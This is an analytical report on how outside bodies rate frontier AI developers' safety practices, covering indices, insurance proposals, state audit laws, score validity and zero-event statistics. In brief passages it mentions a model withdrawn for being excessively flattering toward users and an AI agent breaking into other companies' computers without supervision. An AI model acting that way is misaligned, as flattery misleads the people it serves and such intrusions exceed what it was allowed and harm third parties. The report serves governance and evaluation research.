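# Process Indicators and Outcome Validation in Safety Ratings of Frontier AI Developers

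## What AI safety ratings score, and why they cannot be checked against catastrophes

A safety rating of an AI developer is a grade, score or certificate that an outside body gives a company for how it manages the dangers of its models. The companies rated are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The dangers are mostly catastrophic. A 2026 Connecticut law, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, counts a risk as catastrophic when a developer's model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026). The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as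 murder or extortion without meaningful human supervision.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the industry has not yet had the kind of rare and severe accident experts warn about, so researchers have no direct evidence. Raters therefore cannot rank developers by their catastrophes, as they might rank airlines by crashes. They instead score a company's practices for guarding its models, testing them and responding when something goes wrong.

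### Who rates developers, and what hangs on the result

Nonprofits already publish grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, and SaferAI, a French organisation, rates how well developers manage risk. Other ratings exist mainly as proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors examine safety and security practices from the inside and attach one of several "AI Assurance Levels" to their findings. Insurers would rate developers through the premiums they charge. An industry can also rate itself. American nuclear operators have done so since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants. The operators' mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders, requires its members to belong to INPO, as Trout noted in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance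 for Catastrophic Losses* (2024).

The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to put reputational pressure on companies, but several scholars doubt that this pressure will be enough. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, observes that much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who never bought or used it, so customers have little reason to demand protection against it. Trout adds that a developer wins customers by stopping its chatbot from inventing facts, but gains no reliable advantage over rivals by taking precautions against a rare disaster. Those precautions also take time, and falling behind competitors may put the firm out of business.

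Insurance premiums that fall as safety improves would reward such precautions financially. Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers set the price from what they can observe before any loss: the computing power used to train a model, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the company deploys it. Insurers would charge more when the evidence was thin, so developers could save money by making their systems easier to inspect. Weil also expects insurers to be stricter raters than auditors whom the developer picks and pays, because an insurer that rates too leniently has to pay the claims. He compares such auditors to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which competed for the business of the banks whose securities they graded.

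*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, and suggests a dedicated mutual insurer for frontier developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the argument suits its business, but insurance has worked this way elsewhere. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, American insurers grade how rigorously each community enforces its building codes and set their prices accordingly, and local governments almost always adopt the codes as a result.

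Legislators have meanwhile begun to give outside assessments some legal weight:

- Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, as the Transparency Coalition reported in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.
- Connecticut will run a pilot scheme from July 2027 with up to five approved verifiers. A developer whom someone sues over an injury or damaged property may show the court its certificate, within limits. It may not use the certificate against the state's own enforcement actions.
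- California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, leaves verification voluntary. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. An auditor may take the developer's money, though not on terms that depend on the verdict.
- In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which two Republican representatives proposed in July 2026 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would scale its duties to the size of the developer. Large developers would face annual audits, and BillTrack50 describes an extra layer of continuing assessment by licensed verifiers for the very largest.

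Each of these measures gives a developer a reason to care what an assessor concludes about its practices, although none makes a numerical score decisive. Everyone else therefore has reason to ask whether those conclusions are related to danger.

### The terms, with a stolen model as the example

A model's weights are the file of numbers, produced by training, that makes up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. The table applies the basic terms to the theft of that file.

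| Term | Meaning | In the case of stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Process indicator | A measure of what an organisation does to be safe | Whether two employees must approve every copy of the weights |
| Outcome indicator | A measure of harm that did or did not occur | The damage from cyberattacks that thieves carried out with a stolen model |
| Leading indicator | A measure that changes before the harm does and so could warn of it | A steady rise in the number of staff accounts that can read the file |
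| Barrier | Any safeguard, technical or human, that stands between a fault and the harm | The approval rule, an automatic cut-off for large transfers, an engineer who reads the access logs |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not | An intruder begins to copy the file, and the cut-off stops the transfer |
| Precursor | A near miss or fault on a known path to a catastrophe, which lets analysts estimate the remaining risk | The same intrusion, once analysts know which barriers were left and how often each one fails |
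| Base rate | How often an event happens in a known population over a known time | Thefts of weights per frontier developer per year |

The approval rule is a process indicator by definition, since it describes what the company does. It is a leading indicator only if thefts become more likely when the rule lapses, and that requires evidence. Much of the argument over safety ratings is about whether process indicators are also leading indicators, which is easy to assume without noticing.

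The other distinction is between a near miss and a precursor. A near miss is any close call, including one that nobody can explain. An analyst who calls it a precursor must also explain what would have had to happen next for it to lead to harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the automatic cut-off fails one time in ten, that the engineer overlooks an intruder one time in five, and that the two failures are independent. Multiplying these rates gives about one theft for every fifty intrusions. Theft of the model is not yet a catastrophe, so a fuller estimate would also cover what the thief does with the model and the harm that results.

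### Three practices to follow

Ratings cover too many topics to trace each one through every kind of evidence. Three practices recur in proposals for audits and insurance, and each has a fairly clear connection to a disaster.

Security means protecting model weights and internal systems from thieves and spies, to keep a hostile state or criminal group from stripping a powerful model of its safeguards and using it to attack a power grid or build a weapon. A rater can check who has access to the weights, how the company stores them, and whether hired attackers have managed to reach them.

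Rigour of evaluation is how thoroughly a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities. A rater can look at what the tests covered, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they finished before release. The relevant catastrophe is a public model that turns out to guide amateurs through making a pathogen. Trout cites press reports of leading firms rushing such tests or running them only after release.

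Incident response is what the company does once something has gone wrong. A rater can read the plan, watch a drill and time how long staff take to shut off a misbehaving model. A quick shutoff ought to keep a containable failure, such as an agent breaking into other companies' computers, from spreading beyond anyone's control.

Many developers describe all three in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risks. What a framework should contain is not fully settled, so assessors often help develop the criteria they apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing standards for managing AI risk date from before general-purpose models and address narrow systems, and that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

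### What it would mean to validate a score

Psychologists and statisticians distinguish a score's predictive validity from its construct validity. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts later outcomes. Security scores would have it if developers with high scores later lost control of their model weights less often than developers with low scores. Construct validity is how well the score measures what it is named for. A "security" score that mostly counts pages of published policy may instead measure a developer's openness or legal staffing.

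A rating can predict thefts without measuring security. If big companies published longer policies and also employed better guards, the length of a company's policies would predict theft fairly well, but only until small companies started writing long policies too. An accurate measure of security could also fail to predict thefts during years when no capable thief tried. Construct validity is hard to establish for tests of the models themselves as well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

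A third term, criterion contamination, refers to checking a score against an outcome measure that draws partly on the same information. For example, a panel might read in the newspaper that one developer's model weights were stolen, and lower that company's security grade. If a researcher later compares the panel's grades with a list of thefts compiled from newspapers, the low grade will match the theft, but the match is worthless as validation because the theft produced the grade. It takes effort to keep the two sources separate in a field with only a handful of companies, all of them constantly in the news.

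### Why car insurers can correct their scores

Car insurers also score behaviour. Some use an in-car device to record speed and braking, and set premiums accordingly. The score may begin as a guess, but the insurer can soon check it against claims. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers and its score splits them into two equal groups. If 4 per cent of the "careful" drivers and 6 per cent of the others make a claim within a year, the insurer receives about 2,000 claims from the first group and 3,000 from the second. Chance alone would seldom change that gap of 1,000 by more than 150 or so. If the score were useless, the two counts would be nearly equal, and the insurer would know by the next renewal.

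Crashes are also common enough for researchers to check the ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27 per cent lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and they attribute much of the reduction to design changes that the Institute's ratings prompted. There were enough rollovers to calculate this reduction, whether or not the ratings contributed to it.

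*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that ordinary insurance depends on, including that losses are random, independent of one another and limited in size. When losses are independent, the law of large numbers applies, and the average over many cases settles close to the true rate. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Thefts are not random, because a thief chooses the target and the moment, and may choose the developer whose defences look weakest. Losses may not be independent either, because three model suppliers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, and one defect could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. To show how large losses could be, Weil offers the comparison of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

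There are also too few cases to test the ratings against. If nine developers are divided into a well-rated and a badly rated group, neither group has had a catastrophe. More years of waiting would help less than one might hope, both because a clean record at so few firms is compatible with very different levels of risk and because the models keep changing. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. Last year's clean record therefore comes from a weaker model that was less worth stealing and less able to do damage. Weil proposes reviewing the policy whenever a developer starts a major training run or publishes a model's weights, which would keep the assessment up to date but wouldn't show whether it was right.

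Supporters of insurance fairly point out that insurers have never waited for complete records, but pricing an industry is easier than ranking its members. Weil cites satellite launches, which insurers covered before any satellite had a loss history, and the pools that insured American nuclear reactors from 1957, before any had melted down. Trout and colleagues call nuclear pricing remarkably accurate as early as the 1970s, despite very little data. A discount for good practice, however, assumes that a developer with a better score for incident response is safer than one with a worse score. An insurer can protect itself against ignorance by charging everyone more, but it cannot use that margin to find out whether the assumption is true.

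The insurer's incentive to assess the risk also weakens as the potential losses grow. Weil concedes that extreme, very unlikely catastrophes would hardly affect the premium, because an insurer facing claims beyond its capital goes bankrupt and has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For these risks, he wants insurers to disclose their assessments and to be liable for false ones. Under Connecticut's pilot, the state may withdraw a verifier's approval if a certified model causes the kind of harm the scheme was meant to prevent and that harm exposes a material flaw in the verifier's methods. For catastrophic harms, the state could use this power only after a catastrophe had occurred.

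The remaining hope is that smaller events can stand in for large ones. Weil argues that the precautions that reduce everyday insurable losses, such as tighter security against theft and closer monitoring of agents, are largely the same ones that reduce catastrophic risk. His example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which weakened safeguards and failed containment played the same role they would in a much worse event. The idea is plausible, but one breach cannot establish it. The first question about safety ratings is therefore whether anything short of a catastrophe, such as a near miss, a deliberate test or the experience of another industry, can validate a process score.

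The second question is whether a score keeps its meaning once a good one is worth money or a better position in court. Trout collects cases from both supporters and critics of regulation by insurance, and the critics describe insurers who encouraged clients to tick boxes or keep information hidden. A developer can adopt a two-person rule for copying its weights because it fears theft or because the rule earns a discount. If the discount is the reason, the second person may approve every request without reading it.

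## Reviews of company documents: what today's AI safety ratings measure

Raters seldom see inside frontier AI developers, so they base most public ratings on the companies' policies, their reports on new models and press coverage of their conduct. An insurer who wants to know how well a company guards its models needs to know both how good its documents are, which such a rating measures, and how closely they match what staff do, which the raters themselves are cautious about judging.

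### How the Future of Life Institute makes its index

The Future of Life Institute produced the Summer 2026 edition of its index in six steps.

1. It chose nine companies, mainly by how capable their models are, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.
2. It settled on 37 indicators in six domains. Thirty-five came from the previous edition.
3. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.
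4. Its staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets, which set out the known facts about each company under each indicator.
5. Seven outside experts in machine learning and governance read the sheets for the domains they knew and gave every company a letter grade per domain. Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one expert might base a grade mostly on external testing and another on rewards for finding flaws.
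6. It averaged the experts' grades into a score for each domain, and the six domain scores into an overall score, on the American scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
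| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Averaging the domains gives each the same weight, so the ten indicators on openness, which include whether a company answered the survey, count for as much as the six on how it tests for dangerous abilities. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how far they disagreed, or whether a different panel would also have scored OpenAI (2.28) above Google DeepMind (2.01).

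The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also has trouble telling a company that does little safety work from one that publishes little about its work. It warns that focusing on documents may undervalue safety culture, which it considers crucial but hard to measure.

These limits affect security the most of the three practices this report follows. Companies rarely disclose how they protect model weights, so the index omits this, but it does record whether a company publishes its weights. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their best models without tamper-resistant safeguards.

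Slightly more evidence is available on incident response. OpenAI told the Institute that it has formal response plans and staff on call, and that it can withdraw a model worldwide. It did so in 2025, after an update made one model excessively flattering. That withdrawal was publicly visible, but the only evidence for the plans and staffing is OpenAI's own statement.

Rigour of evaluation has the fullest evidence, nearly all of it from the companies. For instance, the sheet for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cites Anthropic's own report of tests in which nine biologists and two chemists tried to get weapons help from the model. The rating's experts found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using one of its models widely for some time before outside testing finished.

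It also matters which model was tested. The Institute's introduction discusses Anthropic's Mythos at length. Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws, and the company would not release it without tight restrictions. It is presumably the more attractive target for theft, but the test evidence for Anthropic concerns Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general release.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI reviews only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are too large, which safeguards it will use, and who makes and checks the decisions.

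For each criterion, a researcher finds the relevant passage and scores it from 0 to 100 per cent. A score of 0 per cent means the criterion is not mentioned, and 50 per cent means it is covered in moderate detail but with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two other researchers review all the scores for consistency. The team publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can point to the line it rests on.

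Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33. G42, an Emirati company, followed with 24, Meta with 21, Google DeepMind with 20, Microsoft and Amazon with 18 each, xAI and NVIDIA with 16 each, Magic with 11, Naver with 10 and Cohere with 8. A company that copied its peers' best provision on every point would score 54. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI has since revised its online ratings, in July 2026.

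A company's percentage score depends heavily on the criteria used. An early review of company policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75 per cent and Meta 48 per cent. SaferAI's criteria are deliberately aspirational, so a score of 20 per cent does not mean a company has taken a fifth of the precautions it should.

Stelling and colleagues score whether a commitment is present and how fully the company spells it out, but not whether it would work. A developer could define a clear threshold for dangerous abilities, set it far too high and still score well. The researchers write that closing the gap between the typical company and the best provisions could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". An insurer would need the scores to have this predictive validity, but the study cannot test whether they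 do.

SaferAI also marks down vague wording, which California law gives developers a reason to use. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so a lawyer might prefer vague commitments regardless of what the engineers do in practice.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, is meant to measure only openness. It uses 100 yes-or-no items to check what developers disclose about their data, computing power, models and the models' effects. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. The index has decent construct validity as a measure of openness because outsiders can observe what developers disclose. The fall in 2025 does not show that danger rose, but it does leave other raters with less published information to assess.

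### Promises, reports and outcomes

The 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index differ greatly in how much trust they require. The table sorts them by the best evidence an outsider could normally get.

| Kind of evidence | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | 10 | Four on safety frameworks; existential safety strategy; company mandate; quality of whistleblowing policy; EU code of practice; Seoul commitments; statement on superintelligence |
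| Reported practices | 10 | Tests for dangerous abilities; methods for drawing those abilities out; trials of how much a model helps people do harm; independent review; external testing; privacy; military use; internal monitoring; support for outside research; incident reporting |
| Verified or checkable practices | 15 | Four sets of benchmarks; rewards for finding flaws; protection against removal of safeguards; watermarks; safety research; publication of whistleblowing policy, system prompts and behaviour specifications; report to the G7; survey response; statements on extreme risk; lobbying |
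| Outcomes | 2 | Major incidents and the response to them; treatment of whistleblowers |

Some of the placements are debatable. External testing would move to the third row if the testers were independent and free to publish, and the privacy indicator rests partly on a promise. But moving a few indicators would not change the overall picture. More than half of all the indicators rest on what a company says it will do or has done. Of the fifteen that an outsider can check, about half concern whether the company published or said something. For example, confirming that a whistleblowing policy is online does not show what happens to people who use it.

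### Does "Current Harms" measure harm?

The Future of Life Institute says its Current Harms domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four of the domain's nine indicators are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Three concern product features and data policies, and one concerns military work. The ninth, on major incidents, is the only one that directly records harm that happened to someone.

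Benchmark scores are useful evidence because testers can ask every company's model the same dangerous questions and count the refusals, without relying on the company's account. But nobody knows how often a model that refuses under test conditions would also resist a patient attacker. The Institute acknowledges that benchmarks capture only part of the harm and calls them a floor.

Benchmark scores can also be wrong for mundane reasons, such as marking errors. HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark, averages five tests, one of which checks for social prejudice using questions with three possible answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on that test. Guessing would score about 0.33, so it is more likely that the automatic marking rejected the form of the model's answers than that the model got every question wrong. Gemini's published average of 0.87 covers only the other four tests, and including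 the zero would lower it to 0.70. Mistral's model scored 0.14 on the same test, also worse than guessing, but its published average includes that score.

An older worry is that safety benchmarks may measure capability instead of safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of capability, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. A developer can raise its score on such a benchmark just by training a more capable model, which may also be more dangerous. The researchers called it safetywashing when a company presents gains in capability as progress on safety.

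The index has since added six benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that test traits such as honesty under pressure, which do not improve automatically with a model's size. The results differ from a ranking by capability. Google's model came sixth of the eight tested, behind those of xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Meta had no results on these benchmarks or on the other three sets, so the experts had to grade its harms without them.

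The graders looked beyond test results. xAI's model had the third-best average in the Center for AI Safety's collection of tests, but xAI failed the domain after its Grok chatbot generated sexualised images of real people, including children, on a mass scale. Counting such incidents makes the grade a better summary of harm, but it also makes the index harder to validate.

The incident sheets record that DeepSeek left a database of more than a million records open to anyone, and that hackers stole 450 code repositories from Mistral. These two companies ranked at the bottom of the index, but the experts had read about both incidents before grading, so the low scores are not independent evidence that the index tracks security. This problem, called criterion contamination, is worse in this edition because the Institute has added an indicator for incidents. Grades from the December 2025 edition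 would be a cleaner basis for predicting incidents in 2026. A researcher using them would still have to allow for the number of users, since a company whose chatbot serves hundreds of millions of people will face more lawsuits than an equally careful rival with few customers.

### When two ratings agree

Another way to test a score is to compare it with someone else's. The index and SaferAI's study have five companies in common.

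| Company | Index score | Index rank | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 34% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 33% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 20% | 4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 21% | 3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 16% | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. Here the differences between each company's two ranks are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. With five companies, the correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24), or 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orders would agree with the index this well or better, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

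Shared sources are a much more likely explanation for agreement between raters. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence from SaferAI, although its own experts did the grading. It also took its list of published safety research from AI Lab Watch, another rating project. And all these raters read the same company documents. If a framework describes a security team that doesn't exist in practice, two raters can both give credit for it and agree perfectly.

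The correlation is also sensitive to small differences in score. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, and Anthropic one point above OpenAI. The correlation would have been 0.8 if OpenAI had come out ahead of Anthropic, or 1 if Google DeepMind had come out ahead of Meta. The two projects also graded different versions of Anthropic's policy, since SaferAI scored the May 2025 version, which the company replaced in February 2026.

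The index's domains agree suspiciously well. Among the same five companies, no domain gives a lower-ranked company a better letter grade than a higher-ranked one. Companies that are careful in one domain may also be careful in the others. Experts may also let a company's general reputation influence their grades in each domain (the halo effect), or reward companies that publish more. SaferAI stopped scoring model reports and research papers because of this last problem, since companies differ so much in how many they produce.

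AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues rated the two companies almost equally, because Meta's framework described its threat scenarios in more detail while Google's used noncommittal language. They regard the two sets of ratings as complementary measures of different things. An insurer choosing between the companies would still have to decide which of the measured qualities prevents accidents.

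### Whether companies do what they wrote

Researchers can compare some promises with later behaviour. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that a company had disclosed no evidence, so a company with excellent security that it kept secret would also score zero.

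The commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul are simpler to check, because one of them was to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that did so and six that did not, including Mistral and Z.ai (listed under its older name, Zhipu AI). According to the Future of Life Institute, companies without a framework gained marks in the safety framework domain only for having signed relevant safety commitments. It is odd to credit a company for signing a commitment it has not kept. Z.ai received a D- in this domain and Mistral an F.

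xAI did publish a framework, and its description of how AI could lead to a catastrophe earned the second-highest of SaferAI's twelve scores for risk modelling. It had promised to share the results of its tests, yet it released Grok 4 without the usual report. An earlier draft of the framework also contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published the final framework without them.

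Developers publish no safety results far more often than they break a promise. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match safety results to a specific model for 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch day. The companies may have run tests privately. Chinese rules also put less emphasis on voluntary publication, so the Institute briefs its experts on those rules. A rater that treats missing results as missing tests will record some differences in reporting customs as danger.

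Whistleblowing is the one area where the index grades a company's policy and its record separately, and the experts found that the record fell short of the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. An assessor who read only the policy would have missed this. Journalists and lawsuits happened to expose these cases, but nothing comparable reveals when staff ignore a security rule. Audits with access to non-public information are meant to detect such failures.

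### The pause pledges of 2026

A company can also keep its conduct consistent with its documents by changing the documents. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The Future of Life Institute's experts think version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

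The experts concluded that other companies had retreated as well as Anthropic. They found that OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also pulled back. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable replacement.

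The companies explain the changes partly by experience and partly by competition. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings and benefits over more than two years of using it, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with provision for external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A serious argument for such conditions is that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer.

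The objection to promises of this kind is that if each company will hold back only when the others do, none has to move first. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they would support an option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. They did not specify what would trigger such a pause. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on Anthropic's earlier promises when making important decisions.

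The grades hardly reflected any of this. Anthropic had a C+ overall in December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute ranked it first in every domain. In July 2026 it still had a C+, along with the best grade for its safety framework, even though one expert wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts may have thought the new risk reports and outside reviews were worth about as much as the lost pledge. Or they may have given most of the credit for detail, and the new policy was still very detailed. Because the individual grades were confidential, an insurer that had set a premium partly on the strength of the pause pledge could not tell which explanation was right.

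Anthropic makes changes to its policy easy to follow by publishing each version with the alterations marked. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without such records, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. But Anthropic issued four more versions between February and 8 July 2026, and this pace is a problem for raters because SaferAI's score of 34 per cent applies to a policy that is now five versions old.

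Some of the new goals are also easier to check than a distant promise to pause. For one of them, Anthropic committed to building, by January 2027, a method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that works at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounty programmes it had run from April to September. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, but an outsider with access to the data could check that judgement.

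### What departing staff said

Employees know things about a company that its documents don't contain, including whether colleagues take those documents seriously. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but considered current models low-risk. On that view, a company could have its current models under control and still be heading for disaster, and a rating based on current practices would not show this.

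David Robinson's departure from OpenAI bears more directly on the ratings because he had led the writing of the company's safety reports, and raters get most of their evidence on testing from documents of this kind. By early October he had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

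People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and those who stay have careers and shares to protect. Neither man's criticism shows that a particular test was badly run or that a particular report was false. But the Institute had already said that its method may undervalue safety culture, and Robinson was well placed to compare OpenAI's reports with the work behind them. To follow up his complaint, a rater would need to interview the people who ran the tests and see the unreported results.

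## Statistical theory: what can be inferred when no catastrophe has occurred

An auditor who interviewed the testers and read every unreported result would know a developer's practices far better than today's raters do. The auditor would still have no catastrophes to compare those practices with. Statisticians can draw conclusions from a record with no catastrophes, but only weak ones if the record is short.

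### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem when no patient has yet died from a new operation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a simple formula for such cases. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, for n above 30.

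Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of disaster. The chance that all n trials are safe is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is only 5 per cent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

For frontier AI, a trial can be one developer operating for one year. Nine developers with four years each have 36 company-years, although this slightly overstates the records of the youngest. The upper bound is then 3/36, or about 8 per cent a year. The table gives the bound for longer and shorter records.

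| Record without a catastrophe | Company-years | Upper bound on the yearly risk per company |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, 4 years | 4 | 53% (exact formula) |
| Nine developers, 4 years | 36 | 8% |
| Nine developers, 33 years | 297 | 1% |
| Nine developers, 333 years | 2,997 | 0.1% |

If each of nine companies had a yearly risk of 8 per cent, a catastrophe would occur about every year and a half. The record without a catastrophe is only just long enough to rule out a risk that high. To show that the yearly risk at each company is below 1 in 1,000, the same nine companies would have to continue without a catastrophe until well into the twenty-fourth century.

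The record is even less useful for ranking developers. If a rater puts four developers in the safer group and five in the riskier one, the upper bounds on risk are 17 and 14 per cent respectively. The safer group has the higher bound only because it has fewer members.

These figures assume that the risk stays constant. That is reasonable for gallbladder operations, since this year's patients are much like last year's, but a developer's newest model can do things that its model of four years ago could not. If the danger had doubled every year, the first three years would count as an eighth, a quarter and a half of a current year, and the 36 company-years would shrink to about 17. The bound for the latest year would be 18 per cent, and the coming year, which an insurer has to price, would be twice as dangerous as the latest. Safeguards have also improved, so the danger may have grown more slowly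 or even fallen, and the clean record is compatible with either.

Independence is also doubtful, because developers copy one another's methods and a flaw in widely used software could expose several of them at once. In the extreme case, where all nine would fail together or not at all, four years of operation amount to four trials, and the bound returns to 53 per cent.

### Why the upper bound is a poor estimate

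*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues against treating the upper bound as the actual risk, which a cautious insurer might do. One of its examples is a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent for the new agent, twelve times the known risk of the old one, although nobody had any reason to think the new agent was worse.

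Winkler and colleagues start instead from a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs before seeing the data. Their prior has an average risk of 0.15 per cent, the same as for the old agent, with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 0.75 per cent. It carries as much weight as data from 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk falls to 0.022 per cent.

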